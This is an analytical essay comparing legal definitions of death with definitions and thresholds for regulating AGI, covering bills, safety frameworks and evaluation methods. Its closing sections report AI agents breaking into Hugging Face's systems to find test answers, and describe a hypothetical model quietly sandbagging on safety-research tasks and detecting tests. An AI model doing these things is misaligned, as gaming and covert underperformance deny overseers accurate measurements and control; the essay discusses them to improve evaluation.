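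Congress Docket, a site that summarises bills, lists long-term autonomous operation and superhuman cognitive performance among the elements of S. 2938's definition of superintelligence. Including autonomy is useful because a program that pursues a goal for weeks without supervision is more worrying than one that answers difficult questions when asked. But the duty to take part in testing depends on a different definition, which covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The energy secretary could propose another definition, subject to approval by Congress. A company therefore doesn't have to decide whether its model is superintelligent to know whether the law applies, so the word's vagueness does much less harm than it would in a criminal ban.

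The definition of "deployment" in S. 2938 leaves out internal use, a gap that the Sanders bill closes. In the text on congress.wiki, the term means giving someone access to a system outside the developer's custody, which includes releasing it openly. A company that used a very capable model only in its own laboratories would therefore not be deploying it. Anyone who fears superintelligence mainly because it could escape its developer or help build an even stronger successor has reason to worry about internal use too.

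OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI, which the company hopes to build, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This addresses the problem of counting domains, because economists could weight each kind of work by what people earn from it. It also makes the threshold move. If AI does a job for a hundredth of the old price, that job soon makes up a smaller part of the economy, and the work that remains valuable is whatever AI still does badly. A system could automate most of the work of 2018 and still fall short when measured against the work of 2030. This hardly matters in a mission statement, but OpenAI and Microsoft later made contractual rights depend on the term AGI.

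### Giving AGI a score

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues tried to remove this vagueness in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They defined AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the mental versatility and skill of a well-educated adult, which settles whom to compare it with. For the domains they turned to the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists developed from decades of test results and that underlies many modern IQ tests. The ten domains are:

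- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- reasoning about unfamiliar problems
- working memory
- storing new long-term memories
- retrieving long-term memories accurately
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed

Each domain is worth ten points, and the total is the AGI score out of 100. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but none for storing new long-term memories, because it did not keep learning from experience after training. Models have improved greatly since then, so these scores are a poor guide to the models available at the end of 2026.

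Definitions of death have a concept, a criterion and tests. Hendrycks and colleagues supplied all three for AGI, which nobody has managed for the higher-brain view of death. A legislature that adopted their score would still have to choose a passing mark. If it chose 90, a model with perfect marks in nine domains and none for storing memories would pass, although it would forget each day's work by the next day. Hendrycks and colleagues warned about this and compared it to amnesia. The legislature could instead require nine points out of ten in every domain. Then a model that outperformed people at everything except understanding speech would not count as AGI, and a developer could avoid the law by keeping its model's speech recognition poor.

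Another question is what counts as the system. Developers can make up for a model's poor memory by giving it a searchable file of notes. Hendrycks and colleagues regarded such workarounds as hiding a weakness, which makes sense if the aim is to compare a model's mind with a human one. A regulator would care more about what the model can do with its notes, since that is how people would use it.

The score also measures versatility, which is different from danger. A specialised model that could design a pandemic virus but could not see, hear or write an essay would score very low. Hendrycks and colleagues defined dangerous kinds of AI separately, including AI that can engineer pathogens or carry out cyberwarfare. A law aimed at those dangers would do better to use these definitions than a total score, even an accurate one. The score is more relevant to concerns about AI replacing human workers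 in general, or about a system that can do everything needed to operate on its own.

### Enforcing a ban before the disaster

Some campaigners for a ban go further and define AGI by its result, as any AI that could lead to human extinction. A lawyer's objection is that courts can be sure of the result only once it has happened, when nobody would be left to enforce the law. The Sanders bill partly avoids this because its definition depends on what a system is able to do. But the only conclusive proof that a system can destroy humanity is that it does so. Before then, a prosecutor would have to rely on experts who predict that it could, and the company would hire others to disagree.

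People who make this objection often point to the control of nuclear weapons, which concentrates on materials and equipment. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as a "significant quantity", roughly what a country would need for one bomb, and plans its inspections to detect the loss of that much. Inspectors can measure plutonium without having to predict whether a country will go to war. But the figure is a goal for inspections and does not make 7 kilograms harmless or legal to divert. The physics was also well understood before anyone chose the figure, whereas AI researchers do not know of a comparable threshold for superintelligence.

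Another part of the objection is that companies would employ lawyers to find a lawful description of whatever they wanted to build, as multinationals do to lower their taxes. Courts apply vague words such as "reasonable" every day, and society can survive their mistakes, but a failed ban on superintelligence might be impossible to correct. If the only penalty were a fine, some companies would treat it as a business expense. Sanders and Casar propose prison sentences and the dissolution of companies, which would address that problem but make unclear wording harder to defend.

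One reply is that a campaign can ask for a ban on superintelligence and leave the details to the people who draft the law. The 1994 US assault weapons ban partly supports this. It had a simple name, but its text listed particular guns, combinations of features such as pistol grips and folding stocks, and magazines holding more than ten rounds. This exact wording made it possible to apply the law, but some of the listed features had little to do with how deadly a gun was. Manufacturers removed some of them and kept selling very similar rifles, and powerful hunting rifles stayed legal because they had never had those features.

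Another reply is that a vague law can make avoidance harder if officials have enough power. Many tax systems have a general rule that lets the authorities disregard an artificial scheme even when it follows the letter of the law. An AI regulator with a similar power could stop a company that had split one training run into three to stay under a limit. But companies would be less certain about what was legal, and everyone would depend on the regulator's judgement and honesty.

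A more radical proposal reverses the burden of proof, so that a system counts as AGI unless its developer can show that it is incapable of the feared behaviour. Critics compare this to calling a glass of water a nuclear weapon until someone proves otherwise. Supporters answer that the law could exempt classes of obviously safe systems in advance, such as any model no more capable than those of a certain year. That would work for old and small models. But the developer of a new frontier model would still have to prove that it lacked an ability, and a model may fail to show an ability in a test only because the evaluators did not know how to bring it out.

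## The case for a separate line for each legal consequence

Laws on death, like many proposed AI laws, attach several legal consequences to a single finding. When doctors declare a patient dead, they may switch off the ventilator, surgeons may take organs that the patient agreed to donate, and the family may arrange a funeral. Under the Sanders bill, a model that counted as superintelligent would be illegal to build as well as to release. Some philosophers and lawyers doubt that a single line can suit every consequence. They would draw a separate line for each one, based on what it requires.

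### Process or event

In a 1971 exchange in *Science* about whether death happens at a moment, Robert Morison of Cornell University argued that it is a process. Organs fail at different times because some tolerate a lack of oxygen better than others, and parts of the skeleton stay intact long after the heart has stopped. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares dying, on this view, to the gradual change between day and night. Morison thought doctors and families should stop looking for an exact moment and ask when a life was no longer worth prolonging. He was willing to consider the burden on other people as well as the patient's interests.

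Leon Kass, who would draft a model statute with Alexander Capron a year later, replied in the same issue. Kass (1971) saw no need to give up the idea of death as an event, or the search for criteria that show it has happened. He argued that cells and tissues die gradually, but the organism can stop functioning as a whole all at once. Doctors don't have to observe that moment if they can establish afterwards that it has passed. Kass also thought it would be "both wrong and dangerous" to let the interests of relatives, transplant recipients or "society" influence the care of a dying patient.

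Whether death is a process or an event doesn't determine how many lines the law should draw. Lawmakers can still choose one point in a process and use it for every purpose, or attach some consequences to a time before or after an event. American aviation law, for example, uses several times for nightfall. Pilots must turn on their position lights at sunset, may log their hours as night flying from the end of evening twilight, and need recent night practice to carry passengers from an hour after sunset. Nobody has to decide when night really starts, because each rule begins when darkness matters for that rule's purpose.

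### Three questions about one patient

Halevy and Brody (1993), in *Brain Death*, proposed something similar for death. They found that many patients who meet the standard tests for brain death still have some working brain functions, so the tests don't match the legal criterion. They considered six ways to keep a single line and rejected them all. Adding more tests, for example, would raise costs and delay transplants while the organs deteriorated, and the list of tests would grow whenever someone invented a new way to detect brain function. British doctors argued that patients who meet the existing tests will never be conscious again and that their hearts will stop within days. Halevy and Brody answered that this shows the patients will soon be dead, not that they are dead now.

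They concluded that the search for a sharp boundary was itself the mistake. If death meant the irreversible loss of consciousness, doctors might reasonably stop treatment at that point, but few people would accept the burial of a body that was still breathing. If death meant the end of every brain function, burial would be acceptable but surgeons would have lost the chance to use the organs. Halevy and Brody therefore took the practical questions one at a time. Kodama (2007), a Japanese summary of their paper, gives these answers:

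| Question | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| When may doctors stop treatment without the family's agreement? | When the patient has irreversibly lost consciousness | Further treatment is not an appropriate use of medical resources |
| When may surgeons take organs? | When the patient meets the existing tests for brain death | This balances the lives that transplants save against the need for public support |
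| When may the undertaker take over? | When the heart stops | This respects the family's feelings, and minimal care until then uses few resources |

None of these reasons depends on whether the patient is dead. Suppose an accident destroys a man's capacity for consciousness on Monday, he meets the tests for brain death on Thursday, and his heart stops on Saturday. American doctors would declare him dead on Thursday, and all three consequences would follow from that declaration. Under Halevy and Brody's proposal, the hospital could stop treatment on Monday, surgeons could remove his organs on Thursday, and the funeral would have to wait until Saturday.

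The Monday line is the weakest of the three. It requires doctors to know that a patient has permanently lost consciousness, and research since 2006 has shown that some patients who seem unaware can follow instructions mentally. It would also let a hospital overrule the family based on that diagnosis. But a legislature that had adopted separate lines could change this one, for instance by requiring a year's wait, without changing the rules on organs or burial, whereas any such change to a single definition would affect all three.

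Brody later described death as a "fuzzy set", a mathematical term for a set that things can belong to by degrees, usually scored from 0 to 1. In the set of the dead, a healthy person would score 0 and a skeleton 1. Brody thought that a brain-dead patient on a ventilator does not fully belong to either the living or the dead.

### Doing without an exact definition

Winston Chiong argued in 2005 that "death" cannot be defined by a list of conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the leading definitions each get some clear case wrong. If death is the end of the organism as a whole, a severed head kept awake by a machine might count as dead. If death is the loss of personhood, a patient in a vegetative state might too.

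Chiong explained this by comparing the word to "game". Ludwig Wittgenstein thought people apply "game" to activities that resemble one another in various ways without all sharing one feature. Dead things are typically unconscious, motionless, without breath or heartbeat, unable to grow, and decaying. Something with all these features is certainly dead, but nobody has found a shorter list that gives the right answer every time. Some features also matter more than others. Consciousness alone may make something count as alive, whereas a robot can be complex and responsive without being alive.

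Chiong nevertheless kept the whole-brain line. He first ruled out any standard with clear and highly implausible results. The higher-brain criterion fails because it counts vegetative patients as dead, and the traditional heart-and-lung standard fails because it could, in principle, count someone who is still conscious as dead. The whole-brain criterion is practical and has few results that people find unacceptable. James Bernat, the neurologist who helped distinguish concept, criterion and test, disagreed with Chiong about whether death could be defined, but noted in *The Whole-Brain Concept of Death Remains Optimum Public Policy* (2006) that they supported the same criterion. Lawmakers therefore don't have to draw several lines just because a concept is vague, though the vagueness does weaken the claim that one line is the only correct one.

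### Brain death as a legal fiction

Others accept that the law may treat brain-dead patients as dead but deny that they are biologically dead. Shah (2013) compares brain death to the rule that a company is a person. Everyone knows that a company is not a human being, but it resembles one in enough ways, such as owning property and making contracts, that applying existing law is easier than writing new law. Lawyers call this a legal fiction, which means that the law treats something as true for a particular purpose although people know it is false or don't know it to be true.

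Shah, Truog and Miller (2011), in *Death and legal fictions*, found two legal fictions in current practice, one covering brain death and the other covering donors whom doctors declare dead shortly after circulation stops. They considered the practices largely ethical but objected that nobody had told the public about the fictions. In their view, surgeons were taking vital organs from donors who were still alive, and the public was likely to find out. Complete honesty would require major changes to the law, including rules that allow such operations without calling the donor dead. Because those changes would be hard to pass, they recommended openly acknowledging the fictions as a second-best policy. Shah, borrowing a metaphor from the legal theorist Lon Fuller, described a legal fiction as scaffolding that the law should eventually take down.

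Acknowledging the fiction also lets lawmakers and courts limit it. Courts sometimes "pierce the veil" of a company by disregarding its separate legal personality and holding its owners responsible. Shah (2015), in *Piercing the Veil*, wanted judges and legislators to do the same with brain death. They would keep the fiction for stopping treatment and transplants, but set it aside in cases involving religious or moral objections, insurance payments for extended care, pregnant patients or medical research. This is close to Halevy and Brody's proposal, since a patient would count as dead for some purposes but not others.

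Truog and Miller's *Changing the Conversation About Brain Death* compares "legally dead" with "legally blind", a category that includes many people who can see a little. Truog's *Lessons from the Case of Jahi McMath* (2018) makes a similar comparison with the eighteenth birthday, since people are much the same the day before. These examples show that the law can draw a sharp line where nature has none. They are even better support for drawing a separate line for each legal consequence. An American with 20/100 vision sees too well to be legally blind but too poorly to get an ordinary driving licence in most states, and an American of 18 can vote but can't buy alcohol.

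*The intractable problems with brain death and possible solutions*, a medical review, raises two objections to treating brain death as a legal fiction. First, people are supposed to know that a legal fiction is a fiction, but neither the public nor medical professionals are told this about brain death. Second, if brain-dead patients are enough like the dead because they can no longer feel or want anything, so are patients who have irreversibly lost consciousness but are not brain-dead. Supporters of the fiction would need another reason to exclude these patients.

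### Why one line still has defenders

A declaration of death marks a change in the duties of everyone involved. According to *Contemporary Criteria for the Declaration of Death* (2021), a work on Jewish law, the obligation to heal or comfort the dying person is then replaced by obligations to bury the body, mourn and comfort the bereaved. The declaration can matter most for patients without relatives, because there may be nobody to authorise ending treatment.

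Several lines could also confuse people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a family being told that Grandmother is partly dead, but less dead than Grandfather. Supporters of separate lines can avoid this by keeping the word "death" for when the heart stops and allowing surgeons to take organs earlier. Capron and Kass had allowed for something similar by advising lawmakers who needed a different trigger to give it another name.

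This solves the problem of wording but conflicts with the dead donor rule. If a brain-dead donor is legally alive, removing the heart kills the donor. Some philosophers would accept this if the donor had consented beforehand, because they think a patient with no prospect of consciousness cannot be harmed. Requiring consent might even protect donors better than relying on a disputed definition of death.

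But the reason Halevy and Brody gave for their line on taking organs can also justify moving it. They weighed the lives that transplants save against public support. If the waiting list grew and the public became more tolerant, the same reasoning could allow surgeons to take organs from patients in a vegetative state. Kass warned in 1971 against letting the needs of transplant recipients influence decisions about the dying. Under the dead donor rule, a shortage of organs doesn't justify taking vital organs from a living patient, although it can create pressure to redefine death.

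### AGI without a milestone

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) that a company's announcement of AGI would give governments and businesses no particular reason to act. Even a very capable system changes the economy only as companies reorganise their work around it, which can take decades. Its power also depends on what people let it control. A model that can manage an electricity grid is no danger to the grid until someone connects it. Because the effects depend on choices people make after a system's release, Kapoor and Narayanan concluded that people could identify AGI by its importance only in retrospect. By contrast, the first atomic explosion in 1945 was unmistakable at the time.

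The argument about slow adoption is weaker for AI research, because a developer can use a new model in its own laboratories as soon as training ends. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has sped up, mostly with AI's help, suggests that this already matters. But a lawmaker who worries about it needs a rule on automated research, which doesn't require deciding whether the model is AGI.

Company safety frameworks already set separate thresholds for some consequences. Under OpenAI's framework of April 2025, a model that reached the High level in a risk category needed safeguards before release, and one that reached Critical also needed them during development. Anthropic's 2025 policy required stronger protection against both misuse and theft once a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. For a model that could do the work of an entry-level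 AI researcher, it required stronger protection against theft and a written case about the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. Under the European Union's AI Act, by contrast, the provider of a model that enters the systemic-risk category takes on all the extra duties at once.

### One model, three decisions

Suppose evaluators give novices a simulated exercise in making a known pathogen. Ten per cent complete the main steps without help from an AI model, and 30 per cent do with it. When the company adds filters that block dangerous answers, the second figure falls to 11 per cent. The model can also do most of the work of a junior AI researcher.

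*Release.* If the public can use the model only through the company's servers, the filters stay on and the relevant comparison is between 10 and 11 per cent. A regulator might accept that. If the company published the weights, users could run the model without the filters and retrain it to stop refusing. The relevant figure would then be 30 per cent, and the regulator might well refuse permission.

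For internal use, the biological result matters less, because the company can control which employees use the model. The model's ability to do research matters more. The company might let the model write code for new models, with a person reviewing the work, but deny it access to the systems that monitor its behaviour.

Someone who stole the weights would get the model without its filters, so the relevant figure for security is again 30 per cent. The company needs strong security from the time the model acquires this ability, which may be before training ends, even if the company never intends to release the model.

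The company could therefore release the model through its servers, restrict it inside the laboratory and guard its weights heavily. With only one label, a regulator would have to choose between calling the model dangerous, which could block a release that adds little risk, and calling it safe, which could leave its weights poorly protected. But the release is acceptable only while the weights are secure, because theft would make the filters useless. A law with separate lines would therefore have to require the company to reconsider the release whenever its security failed.

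### Regulating the company instead

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), policy analyst Dean Ball and Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed placing duties on the largest developers instead of using the model as the trigger. A law could identify those developers by, for example, how much they spend on AI research and development. Ball and Ramakrishnan argued that many of the risks come from how a company behaves across all its work, including how it protects its research secrets and uses models it has not released. Financial regulators similarly supervise a bank as a whole as well as its individual loans.

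A company couldn't escape such a law by keeping its training runs just below a compute threshold, because the law would cover the company whatever the size of its latest model. The company would also have duties before, during and after training. The FRONTIER Act partly follows this approach, since whether a developer must hire an independent verifier depends on its revenue and AI spending.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal works less well for a small company that builds a dangerous model cheaply. It also determines only who has duties. A law could require a large developer to have good security and a competent safety team without defining a dangerous model, but someone would still have to decide whether a particular model was safe to release. The proposal is therefore easier to combine with separate lines for each decision than to substitute for them.

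### What a single event provides

A model might cross a security threshold in March, an internal-use threshold in May and a release threshold in July. Each crossing may lead to a sensible precaution, but none gives a legislature an obvious occasion to ask whether development should continue, and people outside the company may not notice. A declaration of death, by contrast, has a date and a signature, and a family that disagrees knows what to challenge.

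Separate lines are also easier to change without attracting attention. A company under pressure from a competitor might relax its release rule slightly one month and its internal rule the next, giving a plausible reason each time. A legislature could require public notice of every change, but voters and journalists would have to follow a dozen technical thresholds instead of one.

Rival governments that wanted to stop together would have an even harder time, because they would have to agree on every threshold and trust each other's tests. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty relies on counting operations for this reason. Domestic law can combine the two methods, as the FRONTIER Act would with its everyday supervision and emergency orders. But an official who issued an emergency order would have to show that the risk was imminent, and the company could contest that single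 finding in court, just as families contest a declaration of death.

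## Do the tests show what the law says they show?

When a family contests a declaration of death, a court can check whether the doctors carried out the accepted tests correctly. It can also ask whether those tests, even when done correctly, establish what the statute requires. The Nevada Supreme Court raised the second question in 2015 in the case of Aden Hailu, whose heart stopped before a lower court could answer it. People who write rules for AI face the same problem, because a rule may depend on what a model can do, while evaluators can observe only what it does in a test.

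### What the bedside examination covers

The Uniform Determination of Death Act (UDDA) requires the irreversible loss of "all functions of the entire brain". The current tests still follow the Harvard pattern. Once doctors know what caused the coma and have ruled out the effects of drugs and low body temperature, they check for responses, brainstem reflexes and attempts to breathe without the ventilator. The breathing test now takes about eight to ten minutes instead of three.

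Almost all of these tests check for movement. Robbins and Bernat (2020), in *What Should We Do About the Mismatch Between Legal Criteria for Death*, point out that the brainstem controls the responses doctors look for. If an injury destroyed the brainstem's outgoing pathways but spared the parts of the brain above it, the patient might still be conscious, or able to see or smell, and have no way of showing it. Damage to the brainstem presumably ends consciousness too, because the brainstem helps keep the rest of the brain awake, but doctors can't yet confirm this.

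Researchers using instruments have found other remaining functions in correctly diagnosed patients. According to *The intractable problems with brain death and possible solutions*, about 20 per cent still had some electrical activity on an EEG, and in about 5 per cent the brain still produced an electrical response to sound or touch. In a few case reports, patients began to breathe once their carbon dioxide rose well above the level at which doctors usually end the breathing test.

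The examination also cannot show directly that a loss is irreversible. Brain tissue that gets too little blood stops working before it dies, and at the bedside doctors cannot tell tissue that has stopped working from tissue that has died. They infer that the loss is irreversible from the cause of the injury and from what happened to earlier patients. That record partly reflects doctors' own decisions, because a patient cannot recover after doctors turn off the ventilator. In a study of eight intensive care units from 1970 to 1972, doctors withdrew life support after 24 hours from 114 of the 185 patients who met the criteria. The hearts of the other 71 all stopped within a week.

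The best recent evidence comes from *Taking the pulse of brain death* (2024), which combined 47 articles on 1,610 patients and accounted for when doctors withdrew treatment or surgeons removed organs. It found nine misdiagnoses. One newborn recovered fully, and the other eight patients later showed some sign that conflicted with the guidelines but still had a fatal prognosis. Nobody whose body survived for a week or more after the diagnosis recovered. The tests are therefore a very good guide to whether a patient will wake up. However, the UDDA requires that no brain function remains, and a patient can have a hopeless prognosis while some function remains.

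### The hypothalamus

The hypothalamus, a region just above the brainstem, regulates hormones, body temperature and the balance of water and salt. When the blood becomes too concentrated, the hypothalamus releases the hormone vasopressin through the pituitary gland, and this makes the kidneys retain water. Without vasopressin, a patient passes large amounts of dilute urine, a condition called central diabetes insipidus (unrelated to blood sugar). A patient with no brain function at all should develop this condition unless something else hides it.

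Many patients who pass the tests for brain death do not meet the legal standard, which requires the loss of all functions of the entire brain. In 2021, Michael Nair-Collins and Ari Joffe reviewed 37 studies with 2,546 patients and found that only 1,265, or 50 per cent, showed signs of diabetes insipidus, which is expected when the hypothalamus no longer regulates the body's water balance. *Preserved Hypothalamic Function Does Not Preclude Determination of Death by Neurologic Criteria* (Thomas and Manara, 2022) defends current practice but reports the same figure.

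The hypothalamus may have stopped working in some of the others too. Failing kidneys cannot produce much urine whatever the brain does, and doctors often give vasopressin to maintain a patient's blood pressure. Many of the studies did not explain how they diagnosed the condition. An earlier review, *Hypothalamic-Pituitary Function in Brain Death*, judged the studies too uneven to combine in a meta-analysis.

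In 2023, Varelas and colleagues tried to avoid one of these problems by studying only patients with adequate kidney function. Of the 101 patients, 78 had diabetes insipidus and 23 did not. Small studies that measured vasopressin in the blood have had conflicting results. In one, 7 of 18 patients still regulated their water balance normally, while in another all seven patients had lost this function. The evidence supports only a rough estimate that a quarter to a half of patients keep it.

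Even the lower figure is a problem, because the UDDA requires the loss of all brain functions. If 1,000 patients met the bedside criteria for brain death, about 230 of them might still have some brain function.

Some doctors suggest that dead cells are merely leaking stored vasopressin. But half the vasopressin in the blood disappears within about 18 minutes, so a leak would have to keep supplying the right amount to imitate normal control. If a leak explained a particular case, doctors could wait for the store to run out. Others suggest that the pituitary has a blood supply outside the membrane around the brain, which protects it from the pressure that cuts off blood elsewhere. Thomas and Manara mention this explanation but also report the critics' reply that the cells controlling the hormones lie inside the membrane and lack this protection. In any case, explaining why a function survives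 does not show that it is absent.

### Shewmon's long-surviving bodies

These findings concern whether the tests match the criterion. In 1998 the neurologist Alan Shewmon looked for exceptions to the argument for the criterion itself, which holds that a body without a working brain is no longer an integrated organism and will soon fail.

He searched more than 12,200 sources and found about 175 patients with a formal diagnosis of brain death whose bodies had survived for at least a week. *The intractable problems* counts 67 who lasted two weeks or more, 32 who lasted four weeks, 15 who lasted two months and seven who lasted over six months. The bodies healed wounds, fought infections and kept their internal chemistry stable. Some children grew and went through puberty, and some pregnant women's bodies sustained a fetus until doctors could deliver it.

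The longest survivor was a boy who developed meningitis at age four. He lived for about 20 more years, mostly at home, with a ventilator and a feeding tube. After his heart stopped, an autopsy found no identifiable nerve tissue inside his skull.

Shewmon set out to find long survivors, so his cases cannot show how common long survival is. Average survival in *Taking the pulse of brain death* was 8.0 days. Only 56 of Shewmon's cases had enough detail for statistical analysis, and he accepted a formal declaration of brain death even where the source did not describe the tests. If up to half of the patients who pass the tests still regulate some hormones, as the studies of the hypothalamus suggest, part of the brain may have helped some of his patients survive.

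But a low average is not enough to support the argument from integration, which depends on the claim that a body without a brain cannot be an integrated organism. One clear exception would refute that claim. The boy with meningitis comes close to being one, although an autopsy after 20 years cannot show when the last of his brain stopped working.

Shewmon also compared brain-dead patients with people whose spinal cord has been cut high in the neck. These people may need a ventilator, and their brains have lost most of their control over the body, yet nobody doubts that they are living organisms. Defenders of the brain-death standard can answer that these people are awake. That is a good reason to treat the two groups differently, but it relies on consciousness rather than the brain's control of the body.

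The President's Council on Bioethics, a later advisory body, accepted in 2008 that the older argument might be wrong. It proposed instead that an organism is alive as long as it works to keep itself alive, by responding to its surroundings and acting to get what it needs. By this standard, an unconscious patient who breathes unaided is alive, but a brain-dead patient on a ventilator is not. Critics reply that a brain-dead body also takes in oxygen and food and fights infection.

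An essay in Public Discourse goes further, accepting that Shewmon's long survivors are living individuals but denying that they are human beings. Its example is an accident victim whose lower half is kept alive by surgeons until they can transplant it. The tissue would be alive and human, but it would not be a human being, because it could never feel anything. The essay applies the same reasoning to a body that has permanently lost its whole brain. This argument keeps the whole-brain criterion but relies on much of the reasoning behind the competing higher-brain criteria, and the essay expressly leaves open whether the bedside tests are adequate.

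The old argument had lost much of its credibility by the time lawyers tried to revise the UDDA in the 2020s, but legislatures have kept the criterion. *The Enigma of Brain Death*, a 2025 commentary on the attempted revision, reports that the argument's scientific premise turned out to be wrong.

### Which functions count

One defense of the tests is that what remains in these patients is not a "function". The President's Commission had distinguished functions, which it described as "organized and directed", from mere activity in groups of cells. The World Brain Death Project, an international group of specialists, later defined a function as something a doctor can observe at the bedside, and activity as something only instruments can detect. Under that definition, hormone release would count as activity.

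The Commission's distinction works well for stray electrical signals on an EEG, but not for vasopressin. Adjusting a hormone from minute to minute to keep the blood at the right concentration is organised and directed in any ordinary sense. The newer distinction is no better, because doctors routinely use blood tests to judge how well the liver and kidneys function, and nurses can see at the bedside whether a patient is passing litres of urine.

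Another defence is to accept that these are functions but count only the "critical" ones. Robbins and Bernat read the statute as referring to the functioning of the brain as a whole, so one surviving function need not matter. They concede that the idea remains vague and that nobody has produced a satisfactory list of critical functions. Leaving water balance off such a list is also hard to justify. *Death, unity, and the brain* quotes an earlier defender of brain death who put "neuroendocrine control of temperature, fluids and electrolytes" among the brain's main integrating tasks.

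Some defenders say that a function is not critical if a machine or drug can replace it. But a ventilator replaces breathing, so by this standard breathing is not critical. *The intractable problems* observes that consciousness would then be the only critical function left, which would turn the defence into an argument for the higher-brain criterion.

Thomas and Manara avoid these difficulties by supporting the British definition, which depends only on the capacities for consciousness and breathing. The hypothalamus has no bearing on either. They argue that patients who pass the tests will never wake or breathe again, whether or not they still produce vasopressin. This is a strong argument for adopting the British definition, but it cannot show that a patient in Ohio or Nevada has lost "all functions of the entire brain".

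They also point out that current practice does follow the UDDA's second sentence, which requires "accepted medical standards". But that phrase concerns only the choice of tests. If it also let doctors decide which functions matter, the words "all functions" would not limit their decision.

### The 2023 guideline

In their 2023 guideline, four American medical societies addressed the gap openly, at least for the tests. They advised that doctors may declare brain death "despite evidence of neuroendocrine function". According to MDedge, good evidence was scarce, so the panel voted anonymously, in three rounds, on each of its 85 recommendations.

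The American Academy of Neurology's 1995 standard already treated the absence of diabetes insipidus as compatible with brain death. Fitzsimmons and colleagues report that in 2019 the academy said doctors should still classify patients without diabetes insipidus as dead, even though they did not meet the legal definition. In 2023 it kept the advice but left out the statement about the law.

In *The Grey Matters*, an editorial in the *American Journal of Bioethics*, Derrington (2025) criticises the guideline for justifying this advice mainly by citing earlier guidelines. She also asks why the guideline does not require a scan of blood flow to the brain when a patient's brain still regulates hormones, given how carefully it guards against other errors. Her criticism is fair, because a vote showing what most specialists accept cannot establish that a working hypothalamus is not a working part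 of the brain.

### Four remedies

Robbins and Bernat set out four ways to deal with the mismatch.

To make the tests stricter, doctors could repeat the examination after a waiting period, but nobody knows how long would be enough, and waiting reduces the number of usable organs. They could scan every patient, but scans are expensive, some hospitals don't have scanners, and a scan can miss very low blood flow. They could also require evidence of diabetes insipidus, which would be cheaper to check because intensive care units already measure urine and blood salts. But doctors could then no longer declare death in perhaps a quarter to a half of the patients who now qualify.

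Legislators could change the law to refer to the brain as a whole, but doctors have no test for that. They could also adopt the brainstem criterion, which the existing tests match much better, but the worry that a patient with a destroyed brainstem might still be conscious would remain. Ariane Lewis, Richard Bonnie and Thaddeus Pope proposed a narrower change to the UDDA, which would have allowed doctors to declare a person dead while the hypothalamus still worked. In The Hastings Center's *Revising the Legal Standard for Determining Death*, Shewmon and the ethicist Franklin Miller report that 107 experts signed a statement against this proposal. The signatories disagreed about what death is, but they agreed that it was arbitrary to declare some brain functions irrelevant.

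*Accepting the mismatch.* Doctors and lawmakers could keep both the statute and the tests and say openly that the tests are an approximation. Similarly, when a heart stops, doctors already declare death once the circulation will not restart by itself and nobody will try to restart it, without proving that a restart is impossible. This option is honest, but some declarations of death will be wrong by the law's own standard.

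Robbins and Bernat suggest that revising the law and the tests together might work best. It would also be the hardest option to agree on, and it would reopen the question of whether surgeons should take vital organs only from the dead.

A European transplant conference shows how much easier it is to agree on a definition of death than on tests for it. Procaccio, Glazier and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations for consensus on establishing a unified definition of death*, surveyed 42 experts from 18 countries about donors whose hearts have stopped. At least 75 per cent agreed that death should be defined as "the permanent absence of brain function", but the experts agreed on far less about how doctors should establish it. The definition also omits the word "all" and does not mention hormones, so people on both sides of the American dispute could accept it and still disagree about the same patients.

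### A score depends on the setup

AI evaluators face a similar gap between criterion and test. A capability threshold concerns what a model *can* do, but an evaluation records what it did on certain tasks, in a limited number of attempts and with a particular setup. The setup is the software that presents the tasks and determines what tools or notes the model can use.

Suppose a law required extra safeguards for any model that scored at least 75 per cent on a hacking test, and one model scored 70 per cent without a file of notes and 95 per cent with one.

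Evaluators who reported their results accurately would place the model below the threshold with the first setup and far above it with the second.

If the law is about ability, the higher score is usually the better evidence, because criminals can adapt their software too. Evaluators could try several setups and use the best result, but someone might later find a better one, so a low score shows only that the model failed under the conditions they tried.

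Doctors testing for brain death and evaluators testing AI models have to reason from the same kind of evidence. If one pupil reacts to light, part of the brain works, but a patient who shows none of the reflexes on the checklist may still have some brain function. Likewise, one success can prove that a model has an ability, but a model that fails repeatedly may still have it. In both fields, the decision that is hardest to reverse often depends on negative results, which are the weaker evidence. Doctors declare a patient dead because they found no response, and a company may publish a model's weights because evaluators found no dangerous ability.

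### When the subject reacts to the test

The bedside examination doesn't check the hypothalamus, but a doctor could do so by measuring the patient's urine, and the measurement wouldn't change how the hypothalamus behaves. An AI model, however, may respond to the test itself, so evaluators may test the right ability and still get a misleading result. For instance, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems during a safety exercise were looking for the answers to their assignment. A good mark obtained that way would have shown little about whether they could do the assignment.

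A model could also do worse work because of what the test appears to be for. Suppose evaluators give a model two matched sets of coding tasks, describing one as safety research and the other as ordinary programming. The model completes 10 per cent of the first set and 20 per cent of the second, and does not mention the weaker work in its reports.

An evaluator who used only the safety description would underestimate this model's ability by half. Repeating the test ten times would make the 10 per cent figure more precise but no closer to 20. Evaluators could find the difference by changing the description while keeping the tasks comparable. This method is useful even when nobody knows why a model reacts to a change, but only if evaluators think to vary the right thing.

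A model may also suspect that it is being tested. Suppose it voices that suspicion in 900 of 1,000 test cases. It may have behaved no differently in those 900, but evaluators could compare them with only the other 100, which might be unusual in other ways. Evaluators would also need to know how often the model has the same suspicion in ordinary use. If it nearly always does, its behaviour in tests may still be a reasonable guide.

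Medicine has no close equivalent, because a patient's brain does not respond to the purpose of an examination. The breathing test can affect a patient physically by raising carbon dioxide levels, and Shewmon and Miller warn that this could even destroy an already damaged brain.

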